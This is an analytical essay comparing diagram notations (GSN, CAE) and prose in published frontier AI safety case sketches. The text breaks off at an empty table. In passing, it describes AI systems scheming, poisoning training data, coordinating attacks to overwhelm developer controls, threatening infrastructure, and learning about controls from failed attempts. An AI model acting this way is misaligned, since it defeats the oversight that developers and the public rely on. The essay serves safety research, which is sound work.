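# Diagrams or prose in frontier AI safety cases: how published sketches from 2024 to 2026 set out their arguments

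## Safety cases and three ways to write them down

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries write them before large decisions, such as putting a system into service. Since 2024, researchers, AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, have published outlines of safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some of these outlines are diagrams of boxes and arrows, and others are ordinary text. Engineers who use diagrams usually do so to make their arguments clearer and easier to criticise. *Tool support for assurance case development* (2022) describes the diagram as a "visual index" into the reasoning and evidence of a case. Whether the diagram helps readers find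 mistakes is a separate and harder question.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's example, a model must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which all of this holds (who can use the model, with what safeguards, and for how long).

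Unlike other safety paperwork, a safety case argues that a system is safe. A folder of test reports does not qualify without an explanation of why those tests are enough. Showing that the developer followed a standard or used the best available methods is not enough either, since a developer can do both and still build something dangerous. The developer also bears the burden of proof, so the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Usually the developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a board or a regulator then decides.

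Safety assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to mean following specific rules of product design. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. They later spread to defence, aerospace, software and autonomous vehicles. Critics of safety cases argue that good ones are so hard to write and review that the usual result is false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do and the UK treats them as best practice. Practitioners' approval is some evidence, but it is no substitute for comparing outcomes with and without safety cases. Since there is so little evidence for safety cases in general, we should not expect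 much for any particular way of writing one down.

AI developers came to safety cases through their safety frameworks, company-wide policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise extra precautions for any model that crosses them. By late 2024 sixteen companies had committed to publishing one. A framework leaves open why a model below the thresholds should count as safe, and a safety case has to answer that question for a particular model. Safety cases also let developers change their methods between models while still arguing for the same outcome, which is useful in a field where last year's test may be useless. Governments have reason to be interested too, because a regulator can ask for a convincing argument without first writing detailed technical rules, and the company, which has the expertise, does most of the work. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case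 template for frontier AI*, noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both expressed interest, and that safety cases fit the commitments companies made at the AI Seoul Summit that year. They also judged that nobody could yet write a complete case covering every risk from a frontier model.

### Sketches and templates

So people published partial versions instead. A sketch is an outline of a safety case for a hypothetical system, with some evidence assumed or missing. Buhl and colleagues include one for an imaginary trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free account can use. It makes an inability argument, which is that the model is safe in some respect because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. The sketch names several dangerous abilities and cites evidence that the model has none of them. Buhl and colleagues say they do not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term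 systems.

A template is a reusable argument structure that a developer would fill in for a particular model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the word in much this sense, for a reusable blueprint. Templates differ in how much of the thinking they leave to the user. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe two extremes in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*. A template for a will needs only names and details, because a lawyer has done the rest. A document template in Microsoft Word takes care of the routine parts and leaves the hard part to the writer. For systems that use machine learning, they wanted a scaffold between these extremes, with enough discussion around it that a user could adapt it sensibly.

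This makes gaps harder to interpret than in a finished case. An unsupported claim in a sketch may be a mistake, or the authors may have meant to stop there. Readers need some way to tell the two apart, and one of the diagram languages has a symbol for this.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, influenced by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on argument. Its current definition is version 3 of the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a community organisation registered in England. GSN has six core elements.

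| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Background information, such as a definition |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for choosing or wording a goal or strategy |

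Two connectors join them. SupportedBy, an arrow with a solid head, runs from a claim to whatever supports it. InContextOf, an arrow with a hollow head, runs to the context, assumptions and justifications, which by convention go at the sides. Loops are forbidden, so a goal cannot end up supporting itself.

An author who uses arrows to connect a goal to two goals beneath it is asserting that the lower two, if true, are enough to establish the upper one. A strategy can explain that step but is not part of the argument, and SCSC advises authors to check that they could delete every strategy without changing the logic. An assumption applies to the whole branch below the point where the author attaches it.

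GSN also uses a hollow diamond at the bottom of a goal or strategy to show that the author has not developed that line of argument. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) use it near the top of their diagram in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that a neural network is safe because it has all the properties that safety requires. In the diagram, they develop the goal about reliability and leave a single undeveloped goal to cover the rest, including robustness and interpretability, though they discuss some of those properties in the text. A reader who knows the symbol can see at once that much of the argument is missing from the diagram.

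An assumption and an undeveloped goal differ even when they have the same wording. An assumption is a statement that the author asks the reader to grant without support, while an undeveloped goal is a claim that still needs an argument. An author can mark a statement as either one only after noticing the issue. SCSC presents GSN as a way to document an argument that someone asserts, and says that using it does not make the argument true.

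### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

The other common diagram language, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), is named after its only three main elements. A claim is an assertion about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is the factual material at the bottom of the diagram. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to a claim, and in CAE it has its own node.

That node could hold almost any kind of reasoning. In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) analysed the structure of real cases and derived a small set of standard steps, called blocks. (Assurance cases include safety cases but also cover other properties, such as security.) Bloomfield and colleagues list five blocks, and AI safety cases rely mostly on two of them.

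Decomposition means splitting a claim into narrower claims that together are meant to establish it. To argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, a developer might list the ways it could help an attacker and argue that each one is acceptable. The conclusion follows only if the list is complete and the risks are also acceptable when added together, a condition that is easier to forget.

Substitution means replacing a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing, such as a test standing in for real-world ability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes it as the step that turns "something measured" into "something useful". Bloomfield and colleagues define it as moving to an *equivalent* object, but Goemans and colleagues, adapting the idea for their cyber template, write *similar*. The weaker word seems more accurate for AI, since hardly anyone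 believes that a set of test tasks is equivalent to a real attack, but it also means that the step needs more defending.

Of the other three blocks, concretion gives a vague claim a more precise meaning, calculation or proof derives a value, and evidence incorporation attaches evidence to the claim it directly supports.

In CAE, a side-claim defends a step in the argument by stating why the step is adequate, for example that the list of risks is complete or that a test resembles real conditions. Even direct evidence may need a side-claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives the example of a developer that has successfully tested an emergency procedure for taking down a dangerous system. A side-claim adds that the testing represented real-world conditions, because otherwise the developer has shown only that the procedure worked during a drill.

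Side-claims are therefore the first place to look for problems, and it is a little worrying that authors often leave them out. The published AI cases are mostly outlines, and Bloomfield and colleagues say that they frequently omit side-claims when outlining a case, for brevity, but that a real application would have to state and justify them.

Authors can also record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of the claim, from undercutting ones, which are reasons to doubt that the claim is as well supported as it appears. A report that a model had carried out a real attack would rebut the claim that it cannot. Learning that testers had given the model broken tools would undercut the claim, because its failure in the test would then be little evidence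 that it cannot carry out an attack.

Version 3 of GSN added a comparable feature. A critic can attach a goal or a solution to any part of the diagram with a dashed arrow, which the standard calls a challenge, and an element defeated by a challenge is crossed out. SCSC warns that critics can easily challenge sound evidence when the fault lies in what the author inferred from it.

### Prose, numbered claims and structured prose

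A prose case is a safety argument written as ordinary text, with or without numbered claims. All safety cases once took this form. In *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*, Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023) repeat the common complaint that natural language can leave the argument unclear or even incomprehensible, but they cite earlier literature for this and do not test it. They also describe an intermediate form called structured prose, in which every statement is labelled with its role and the layout shows which statements support which.

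Their example is a safety case for a map system, printed once as structured prose and once as a GSN diagram. The top goal is the claim that the system is acceptably safe, and the goal below it is the claim that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced all identified hazards. The strategy is to address the hazards one at a time, and the case ends with evidence about a single hazard, H1. Each labelled line in the text has its own shape in the diagram. Sivakumar and colleagues worked with the text version because GPT-4, the language model they were testing, produces text.

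Both versions also assume that the developers have identified all hazards, and much of the argument depends on this. In CAE, this assumption would be the side-claim of a decomposition and would need a supporting argument. Here it is a GSN assumption, so it needs no argument in either the text or the diagram.

Converting structured prose into a diagram is close to mechanical, but converting plain prose takes judgement. SCSC recommends marking the claims, evidence and assumptions with coloured highlighter, then working out the links between them before drawing. If the links are not obvious, the converter has to search the document for them, and two careful people could presumably produce different diagrams. Still, the same argument can be put in either form, which shows that form and logical content are separate choices. An author can argue rigorously in paragraphs or carelessly in GSN. Even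 Bloomfield and colleagues, who use diagrams throughout, insist that "a case is far more than the graphical presentation".

### One argument, written out each way

In an invented example, a developer wants to show that a model cannot find exploitable flaws in unfamiliar software. Its staff assemble 40 test tasks, decide in advance that a model solving fewer than 12 lacks the ability, and find that this model solves 3.

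In plain prose the case might read:

> The model cannot find exploitable flaws in unfamiliar software. We gave it 40 test tasks and it solved 3, below our threshold of 12. The tasks are representative of the real work.

The last sentence states the assumption that the test represents the real task. Readers can see it easily enough here, but the author didn't have to give it a sentence. They could have left that sentence out and written "40 realistic test tasks", and only the word "realistic" would have conveyed the assumption.

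Numbering the claims makes that harder to do by accident:

1. The model cannot find exploitable flaws in unfamiliar software. (From 2 and 3.)
2. The model solved 3 of 40 test tasks, below the threshold of 12.
3. The test tasks represent the real task.

A reviewer can now write "I don't accept 3" and everyone will know what they mean, even though the argument is still in prose and uses no special notation.

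In GSN, written as structured prose, the same argument looks like this:

- **G1 (goal):** The model cannot find exploitable flaws in unfamiliar software.
  - **S1 (strategy):** Argument by appeal to performance on test tasks.
    - **A1 (assumption):** The test tasks represent the real task.
    - **G2 (goal):** The model solves fewer than 12 of the 40 test tasks.
      - **Sn1 (solution):** Test report, 3 of 40 solved.

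In the drawn version, A1 would be an oval beside the strategy, showing that the author states it explicitly but doesn't support it. The author could instead make it a goal next to G2, with a hollow diamond underneath to show that an argument is still missing. A third option is to support that goal with evidence, perhaps a study comparing the tasks with the work of professional security testers. GSN allows all three and leaves the choice to the author.

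In CAE the step from the test to the real ability is a substitution, and the assumption becomes its side-claim:

- **C1 (claim):** The model cannot find exploitable flaws in unfamiliar software.
  - **Arg1 (argument, substitution):** Performance on the test tasks stands in for real ability.
    - **W1 (side-claim):** The test tasks represent the real task.
    - **C2 (claim):** The model solves fewer than 12 of the 40 test tasks.
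      - **Arg2 (argument, evidence incorporation):** The test result directly supports C2.
        - **E1 (evidence):** Test report, 3 of 40 solved.

W1 is itself a claim, so a reader can reasonably ask what supports it. But outlines often omit such claims for brevity, and without W1 the argument from evidence to conclusion has no visible gap.

All four versions have the same weak point, meaning a claim, inference or piece of evidence that has little support and whose failure would bring down the conclusion. Here it is the inference from performance on the tasks to performance on real software. If the tasks are unlike real software, the score could be accurate and the conclusion still false. SCSC warns about this situation, in which the evidence is sound but the inference should be challenged. The score itself is hard to explain by bad luck. If the model had a 30 per cent chance of solving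 each task independently, which would put it right at the threshold on average, it would solve 3 or fewer out of 40 only about six times in 10,000.

Each version also needs a claim that the test brought out the best the model could do, but none includes one. Perhaps the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time, and it would have solved 20 tasks with better tools or more time. Yet the GSN version follows the rules of GSN, the CAE version has an explicit side-claim where one belongs, and the prose reads smoothly. Having to fill in W1 might have led an author to think about everything that could make a test misleading, and so to notice the omission, but the author might equally have written the one obvious sentence and thought that was enough.

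Anyone who argues for either kind of diagram, or for prose, therefore needs two kinds of evidence. The first is evidence that the form helps authors find gaps in their own arguments. The second is evidence that it helps other readers find the gaps that remain. Experiments on readers can provide only the second kind.

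## Which form each published document used, and the reasons its authors gave

Across seven documents published between March 2024 and January 2026, people writing safety cases for frontier AI have tried both kinds of diagram as well as text. The earliest, *Safety Cases* by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), is a long guide to the arguments a developer could use to show that its systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Goemans and colleagues published the cyber template in November 2024. In the same month, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues published *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, which is about models that pursue goals their developers did not intend and hide the fact. Korbak, Clymer and colleagues published *A sketch of an AI control safety case* in January 2025.

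Two more appeared in May 2025. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a model trained through debates would be honest enough to do research inside an AI company. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) covers the protections that stop people from using an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. The most recent of the seven is the library of templates in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*.

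| Date | Document | Authors' institutions | Form | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues | Columbia, Harvard, Cambridge, Center for AI Policy | Prose, with the overall case summarised in GSN | Standard in the UK; like a flow chart; makes the structure clear to evaluators |
| November 2024 | Balesni and colleagues | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research, UC Berkeley, Truthful AI, independent researchers | Prose, with one example case in both CAE and numbered text | Follows Goemans and colleagues |
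| November 2024 | Goemans and colleagues | Centre for the Governance of AI, UK AI Security Institute | CAE, with prose commentary | Simpler to look at than GSN; accessible to newcomers |
| January 2025 | Korbak and colleagues | UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research | CAE, according to Buhl, Pfau and colleagues | Buhl, Pfau and colleagues report none |
| May 2025 | Buhl, Pfau and colleagues | UK AI Security Institute, Centre for the Governance of AI, New York University | CAE, with prose commentary | Follows Goemans and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues |
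| May 2025 | Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues | Redwood Research, MATS, MIT, UK AI Security Institute | Numbered text | None given |
| January 2026 | *A Structured Approach* | CSIRO's Data61, University of Ottawa | CAE | None given where it introduces CAE; cites recent work that uses it |

Every document that includes diagrams also contains a great deal of prose, so its authors were choosing whether to add a diagram and in which notation. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe sixteen example arguments in ordinary paragraphs and use GSN only to summarise how a developer might combine such arguments into a whole case. Balesni and colleagues also explain their main arguments in prose. They draw diagrams only for a worked example, about a hypothetical agent that prepares training data inside an AI company and might poison it. They present this example as a short CAE diagram, as an indented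 numbered list and, in an appendix, as a more detailed CAE diagram.

Goemans and colleagues rely on the diagram more than most. They keep the wording in the boxes short "for improved readability" and define their terms in an appendix table, so a box can be hard to understand without the commentary. For example, one claim in the template is that the model "cannot uplift" a certain kind of attacker. They explain in the prose that this means the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above. A reader who looked only at the diagram could easily think the claim was that the model gives no help at all.

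### From recommending GSN to using CAE

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues briefly explain their choice of GSN in two places. In their summary, they say they are following UK standards. Later they recommend that developers use GSN to relate claims to subclaims because it resembles a flow chart, is standard for safety cases in the UK, and is meant to make an argument's structure clear to evaluators. The first two reasons are both about familiarity. Clarity is a more ambitious reason, but the only source they cite is the GSN standard, which defines the notation and is not a study of how well people read it.

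Their own diagram shows how large a GSN diagram can get. It covers a six-step method that starts with a description of the system and ends with the risk from many AI systems acting together, and in the caption they tell readers to zoom in if they want to read the boxes. They coloured the boxes by step, noting that GSN diagrams do not usually have colours. The size does not make the diagram a bad summary, since the same case would be long in text too, but a reader who has to zoom in sees only part of the structure that the diagram is meant to show.

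Eight months later, Goemans and colleagues chose CAE over GSN for nearly the same reason. They describe both notations and say that CAE's "visual syntax is less complicated than GSN". They use CAE to make their paper more accessible to readers who are new to such notations. The discussion takes a paragraph and a sentence.

Comparing CAE's three elements with GSN's six makes CAE look a little simpler than it is in practice. The cyber template also has side-claims, defeaters and "out-of-scope" claims, which show where the cyber argument would fit into a full safety case, and its readers have to distinguish a decomposition from a substitution. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues provide a key with ovals for claims, parallelograms for arguments, boxes for evidence, red ovals for defeaters and grey shapes for context, as well as three types of argument step. With these additions, a newcomer has about as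 much to learn as with GSN. CAE may still be easier, because several of its extras are just claims in a different colour or position, whereas GSN has separate shapes for assumptions and justifications. But CAE is "less complicated" mainly in its basic notation, and these authors needed additional elements.

The two recommendations are also aimed at different readers. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues have in mind evaluators, who might work for a regulator or an industry committee. They note that six industries in the UK use safety cases, so an evaluator recruited from one of them may well know GSN already. Goemans and colleagues describe a reader closer to an AI researcher opening a safety case for the first time, who probably does not know GSN. Both papers may therefore be right about their own readers. This would be fairly easy to check by giving regulators and AI researchers the same argument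 in each notation and asking them which claims support which, but neither paper reports such a test.

After November 2024, papers explained their choice of notation less fully. Balesni and colleagues say in a figure caption that they follow the notation in the "concurrent work" of Goemans and colleagues. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say that they follow both Goemans and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues, and they add an appendix explaining the symbols. Neither paper compares CAE with GSN.

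Precedent is a perfectly sensible reason for choosing a notation. Someone who has worked through the cyber template can read the debate sketch without learning a new set of symbols. The sketches also belong to something like a series. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues had sorted safety arguments into four categories:

- **Inability:** the system is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- **Control:** the developer's restrictions would prevent one.
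- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one but reliably behaves well.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

They expected developers to move down this list as AI systems became more powerful. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues describe their sketch as the first detailed one for the third category, after others had covered the first two. A common notation presumably makes such sketches easier to compare and, eventually, to combine.

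Later authors adopted the categories from the March 2024 paper but dropped its notation, GSN, without arguing against it. Goemans and colleagues cite the paper for its categories and do not discuss its advice on notation. They say that the templates for autonomous vehicles by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues influenced how they structured their case. Their acknowledgements also thank Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the paper on CAE's building blocks. This does not show that he influenced their choice of notation, but it does show that they were in touch with one of CAE's main developers, and people tend to use whatever notation is most readily available.

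### A case in numbered text

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues used neither notation. They wrote their safety case as an indented list in which [C] marks a claim, [E] marks evidence, and each claim supports the one it sits beneath. This is what Sivakumar and colleagues call structured prose. The top claim, C0, is that the AI assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold. Three claims support it:

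- **C1:** the assistant can push risk above the threshold in only one way.
- **C2:** risk through that route stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its policies.
- **C3:** the safeguards will remain in place.

Most of the detail is under C2. For example, the authors argue there that the people hired to break the safeguards are more competent on average than the novices who might misuse the assistant. They list five pieces of evidence, including the size of the payments for success and the absence of company shares that might tempt the testers to try less hard.

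The authors don't say why they chose this form. The paper has more than a dozen figures, which show the safeguards, the testing procedure and the model that converts test results into an estimate of risk, but the safety argument itself appears only as text. The authors may have chosen text because the evidence entries are long. For instance, to show that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones, they have to explain that the developer patches weaknesses more often during the test than after release, and why experts think this difference doesn't favour the developer. This takes two full sentences, which would be awkward to fit into a box in a diagram. The authors would have had to shorten the explanation or move it into a commentary, as Goemans and colleagues did.

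Numbered text can have small problems of its own. The claims under C2.2.1 start at C2.2.1.2, with no C2.2.1.1 in either the outline at the front of the paper or the full case. This may be a slip, or the authors may have deleted a claim without renumbering the rest. Readers can at least see the gap in the numbering, though the argument itself may not be missing anything.

### Did anyone cite evidence about finding flaws?

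Where these authors explain their choice of form, they cite familiarity, ease of reading and precedent. None offers evidence that their chosen form helps readers find flaws, so we can learn very little from their choices about which form makes weak points easier to see. This is only a minor criticism, because the papers are mainly about AI risk and an unreadable argument is hard to criticise in any notation.

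Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues recommend GSN, but they give outside experts the job of catching omissions. They cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who argued that safety cases often leave out important considerations and that evaluators may not notice. They also cite Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which raised a similar concern. They propose that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system and that evaluators read both sides before deciding, ideally after several rounds of argument and discussion in person. They suggest that regulators fund these critics, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. This division of labour seems sensible, because a diagram cannot include a threat that its makers did not think of.

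Goemans and colleagues come closer to a claim about flaws when they hope that stating the reasoning behind a safety decision explicitly can reveal specific points of disagreement. That is plausible, but it applies equally to numbered claims in text. At the end of their paper, they say it is still hard to know whether a safety analysis is complete, for example whether the developer has identified every relevant way of causing harm. They call this perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases, leave it to future research, and do not suggest that CAE solves it.

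Buhl, Pfau and colleagues report that writing their sketch clarified their thinking and gave them ideas for research. But they had no text-only version to compare it with, so the benefit could have come from the diagram or just from writing the argument down.

*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) lists the choice of notation as an open problem. All four authors had co-written the cyber template, which used CAE, a few months earlier, and three of them used CAE again in the debate sketch. People can follow a convention for convenience while doubting that it is the best one, so their repeated use of CAE may not reflect a considered judgement in its favour.

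### How many independent choices were there?

By a simple count CAE is well ahead. Five of the seven documents use it, against one that uses GSN and one that relies on numbered text alone. But the first four CAE documents come from a small and overlapping group of people:

- Tomek Korbak co-wrote three of them: the cyber template, the scheming paper and the January 2025 sketch.
- Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the cyber template, the January 2025 sketch and the debate sketch.
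- Marie Davidsen Buhl co-wrote the cyber template and was first author of the debate sketch.

The debate sketch follows the two earlier papers, but three of its four authors are partly following their own work. The scheming paper also cites the cyber template for its notation, so the four uses of CAE may be closer to one decision that colleagues repeated than to four separate judgements that CAE is better.

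Joshua Clymer's record is the most varied, with work in all three forms within fifteen months. He was first author of the paper that recommended GSN in March 2024, a co-author of the scheming paper and the January 2025 sketch, and first author of the case in numbered text in May 2025. He may have changed his mind or gone along with his co-authors' preferences, but he does not seem to have thought that one notation was essential. The UK AI Security Institute does not appear to have imposed one either, as its staff helped write all four of these CAE documents and the case in numbered text.

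The use of CAE in *A Structured Approach* looks more independent, since the paper comes from institutions in Australia and Canada and shares no authors with the others. But it cites the cyber template as an example of recent CAE work, so precedent probably played some part. Its review of 112 studies, which concludes that the CAE structure is "widely adopted in form", might seem to be the best evidence of CAE's popularity.

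This is weaker evidence than it sounds because of how the reviewers chose and sorted the studies. Their search terms included GSN, but they limited the review to work that explicitly links AI safety cases with CAE, apart from some older papers kept for their general principles. They also scored each study partly on its relevance to CAE and dropped those with low overall scores. Both choices made the review likely to find a lot of CAE. When the reviewers sorted the studies into types of claim, argument and evidence, they included some whose content seemed to fit a category even though the authors had not described it in those terms. The reviewers acknowledge that this leaves room for bias in interpretation. It also means that a study can appear in their CAE classification even if its authors never chose CAE.

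## The case for Goal Structuring Notation

Only one of the seven AI documents uses GSN, but the notation has a much longer record outside AI. Someone who thinks AI developers should have kept it can point to that record, the advice that comes with the notation, and the engineers who already know how to use it.

According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, York's researchers developed GSN in response to the common complaint that narrative text makes safety arguments unclear. York wrote this for the UK's 2014 assessment of university research, so it is the inventor's own account, though it includes early failures. The researchers first tried to apply Toulmin's ideas about argument directly and found that engineers needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. Early users such as Rolls-Royce then got promising results, but these were inconsistent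 because the notation had no settled definition. In 1998 Tim Kelly, a York researcher, published a definition and a step-by-step method. AI researchers who adapt a notation themselves may repeat some of these mistakes.

The current standard sets out a six-step method in which the author states a goal, records the basis for stating it, chooses a strategy, records the basis for the strategy, works the strategy out into narrower goals, and identifies solutions. In recording each basis, the author writes down what they are taking for granted. SCSC also describes common errors, including "Jumping Ahead" and "Leaps of Faith". The standard offers all of this good advice about skipped steps as guidance, however. Its binding part defines the symbols and their meanings, so an author can follow every binding rule and still skip a step in the argument.

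Supporters also like the way GSN separates assumptions and context from claims. In the data model of the Object Management Group (OMG), which sets software standards, a GSN assumption is itself a claim, labelled "assumed", and a justification is a claim labelled "axiomatic". A solution is an artefact, such as a test report. So GSN separates claims that the author argues for from claims that the author asks the reader to accept. Prose can mix the two, as the phrase "40 realistic test tasks" did.

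GSN also makes safety cases easier to update, which matters more for AI than for most machines because AI companies change their models and tests every few months. Kelly and McDermid (2001), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, argue that conventional safety cases are hard to update because people cannot easily see their individual parts or how those parts depend on each other. GSN shows these dependencies as arrows. If a developer finds that a test was faulty, a reviewer can start at that test and follow the arrows upwards to every claim that relied on it.

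There is less evidence that engineers get these benefits in practice than GSN's long record suggests. *Turning Up the HEAT on Safety Case Construction* (Chinneck, Pumfrey and Kelly, 2004) describes a project to replace a helicopter's mechanical flight controls with electronic ones. The team chose GSN for its "perceived merits of ease of construction and clarity of review" and then assessed those merits against their experience. York cites the paper as a discussion of the benefits. But one of its authors had developed GSN, and we cannot learn from a single project how the same team would have done with text.

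AI developers also do not need GSN to draw on established practice. According to iTeh Standards' *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international standard for assurance cases does not require graphical notation and sets no requirements for the quality of a case's content.

### A six-step safety case for frontier AI

Clymer and colleagues recommended GSN partly because evaluators in the UK already know it, and their own example shows how it might work for frontier AI. The object of their safety case is a "macrosystem", meaning all the AI models a developer wants to deploy together with the people and other software around them. They adapted their six steps from traditional techniques such as Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, in which engineers go through the ways a system could fail and what would follow from each failure. (These are different from the six steps in the GSN standard.)

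1. Define the macrosystem and the decision, such as giving 1,000 people access through a chat console.
2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes.
3. Justify assumptions about the setting that do not depend on how the AI behaves.
4. Split the macrosystem into subsystems.
5. Assess the risk from each subsystem acting alone.
6. Assess the risk from subsystems acting together.

The top goal is that the macrosystem will not cause a catastrophe. Step 2 breaks this into more concrete goals, including G02, that all the AI systems' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) will remain on the company's servers. Clymer and colleagues then break G02 down further. One of the resulting goals, G07, is that outsiders will not steal the weights without meaningful help from AI systems. Whether G07 is true depends on the thieves' abilities and the company's security, so the developer could support it by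 having outside auditors try to break in. Decomposition is useful here because it shows that a vague claim about AI catastrophe rests partly on ordinary computer security, which security specialists can check without settling anything about AI.

A subsystem might be one copy of GPT-4 along with the models that monitor its outputs. Splitting the macrosystem this way lets the developer study small pieces first. Steps 5 and 6 together cover every case, since a catastrophe must involve either one subsystem or several. The lists within each step are less certain to be complete. For step 6, Clymer and colleagues describe AI systems attacking all at once to overwhelm the developer's controls, threatening to shut down infrastructure that people depend on, and pooling their intelligence, but say the list is not comprehensive. UK Ministry of Defence guidance, *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*,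 supports giving interactions a separate step. It advises authors to document interactions between systems in the diagram or the accompanying argument.

The text around the diagram contains much of the difficult reasoning. In step 5, for example, it would be natural to give each of *n* subsystems an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, which makes the overall risk 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Clymer and colleagues reject this formula because developers would react to failed attempts. Suppose that the developer withdraws all of its AI systems as soon as it catches one making a serious attempt. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. Once attempts have begun, and if each is independent of the others, the probability of this is

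P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of getting caught (both invented figures), the chance that an AI system succeeds before it is caught is 1/21, or nearly 5 per cent. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Clymer and colleagues point out that they would not be, because a system that fails without getting caught may learn something about the controls. They suggest allowing the systems some practice attempts before measuring how often they succeed. A reviewer who doubts the final number would probably start with the independence assumption, and would find it discussed in the text.

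Clymer and colleagues also suggest that developers could assign a probability to each claim in the diagram and combine the probabilities, treating vertical connections as "and" and horizontal ones as "or". But two of their example goals are that the weights will stay on the servers and that the AI systems will not develop weapons of mass destruction, and the safety case needs both. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 81 per cent. The "or" formula would give 99 per cent, which is correct only when either claim would be enough by itself. They may have meant alternative arguments for the same claim, but basic GSN uses the same arrow for both situations, so someone doing the calculation has to read the boxes to know which formula applies.

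### The York argument

Two years later, three York researchers, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), made a more pointed case for GSN in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They criticise existing AI safety cases and offer their own GSN argument as a better foundation. They say that developing such an argument should help its writers examine the steps they have taken and find gaps in them. Ibrahim Habli also contributed to the GSN standard.

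Their top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. Curly brackets around each of the main terms show that a developer must fill in the details. The strategy below it is to argue about identified hazardous events, and the diagram develops two of them:

- **Deceptive alignment**, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while hiding different ones.
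- **CBRN capabilities**, meaning that the model gives users chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material that they should not have.

For each one, the goal is that the developer has sufficiently controlled the problem. Three goals support it: sufficient controls during development, at deployment and after deployment. Below these are more specific goals with solutions attached. Under CBRN, for instance, the developer would limit what the model can learn before training begins, use later training to limit what it reveals, verify users' identities, and monitor outputs once the model is in use.

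The diagram also contains an assurance claim point, a mark introduced in version 3 of GSN to show that the author makes a further claim about how much confidence a part of the argument deserves. The one that Feakins and colleagues write out concerns whether the list of hazards is complete and relevant. This improves on the map-system example, which treated completeness as an assumption that needed no support. Feakins and colleagues at least promise to address it, but they have not yet done so, and the list itself ends in "etc".

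Like Clymer and colleagues, Feakins and colleagues leave some important matters out of the diagram. Their text explains that someone has to decide how much remaining risk to tolerate. Their example is a developer that cannot remove all CBRN information from its training data. The developer trains the model on human feedback to compensate, adds another kind of safety training because the feedback is imperfect, and accepts that the feedback may have made the model more sycophantic. The diagram has no node for that trade-off or for a tolerable level of risk, so two readers could agree with every box and still disagree about what "sufficiently controlled" means.

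They also use their own terms a little loosely. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. Deceptive alignment is a property of a model, so it fits the first definition better, but they list it as a hazardous event and call it a hazard elsewhere. This inconsistency matters more because careful hazard analysis is their main recommendation.

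### Ten solutions and no results

Feakins and colleagues' rule for evidence is that solutions "are not claims but references to data or results". This agrees with OMG's data model. The rule makes sense because a claim can be false and so needs support, but in GSN nothing goes underneath a solution. Their own diagram has ten solutions.

| Hazard | Evidence in the solution | Outside source cited | Result given |
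|---|---|---|---|
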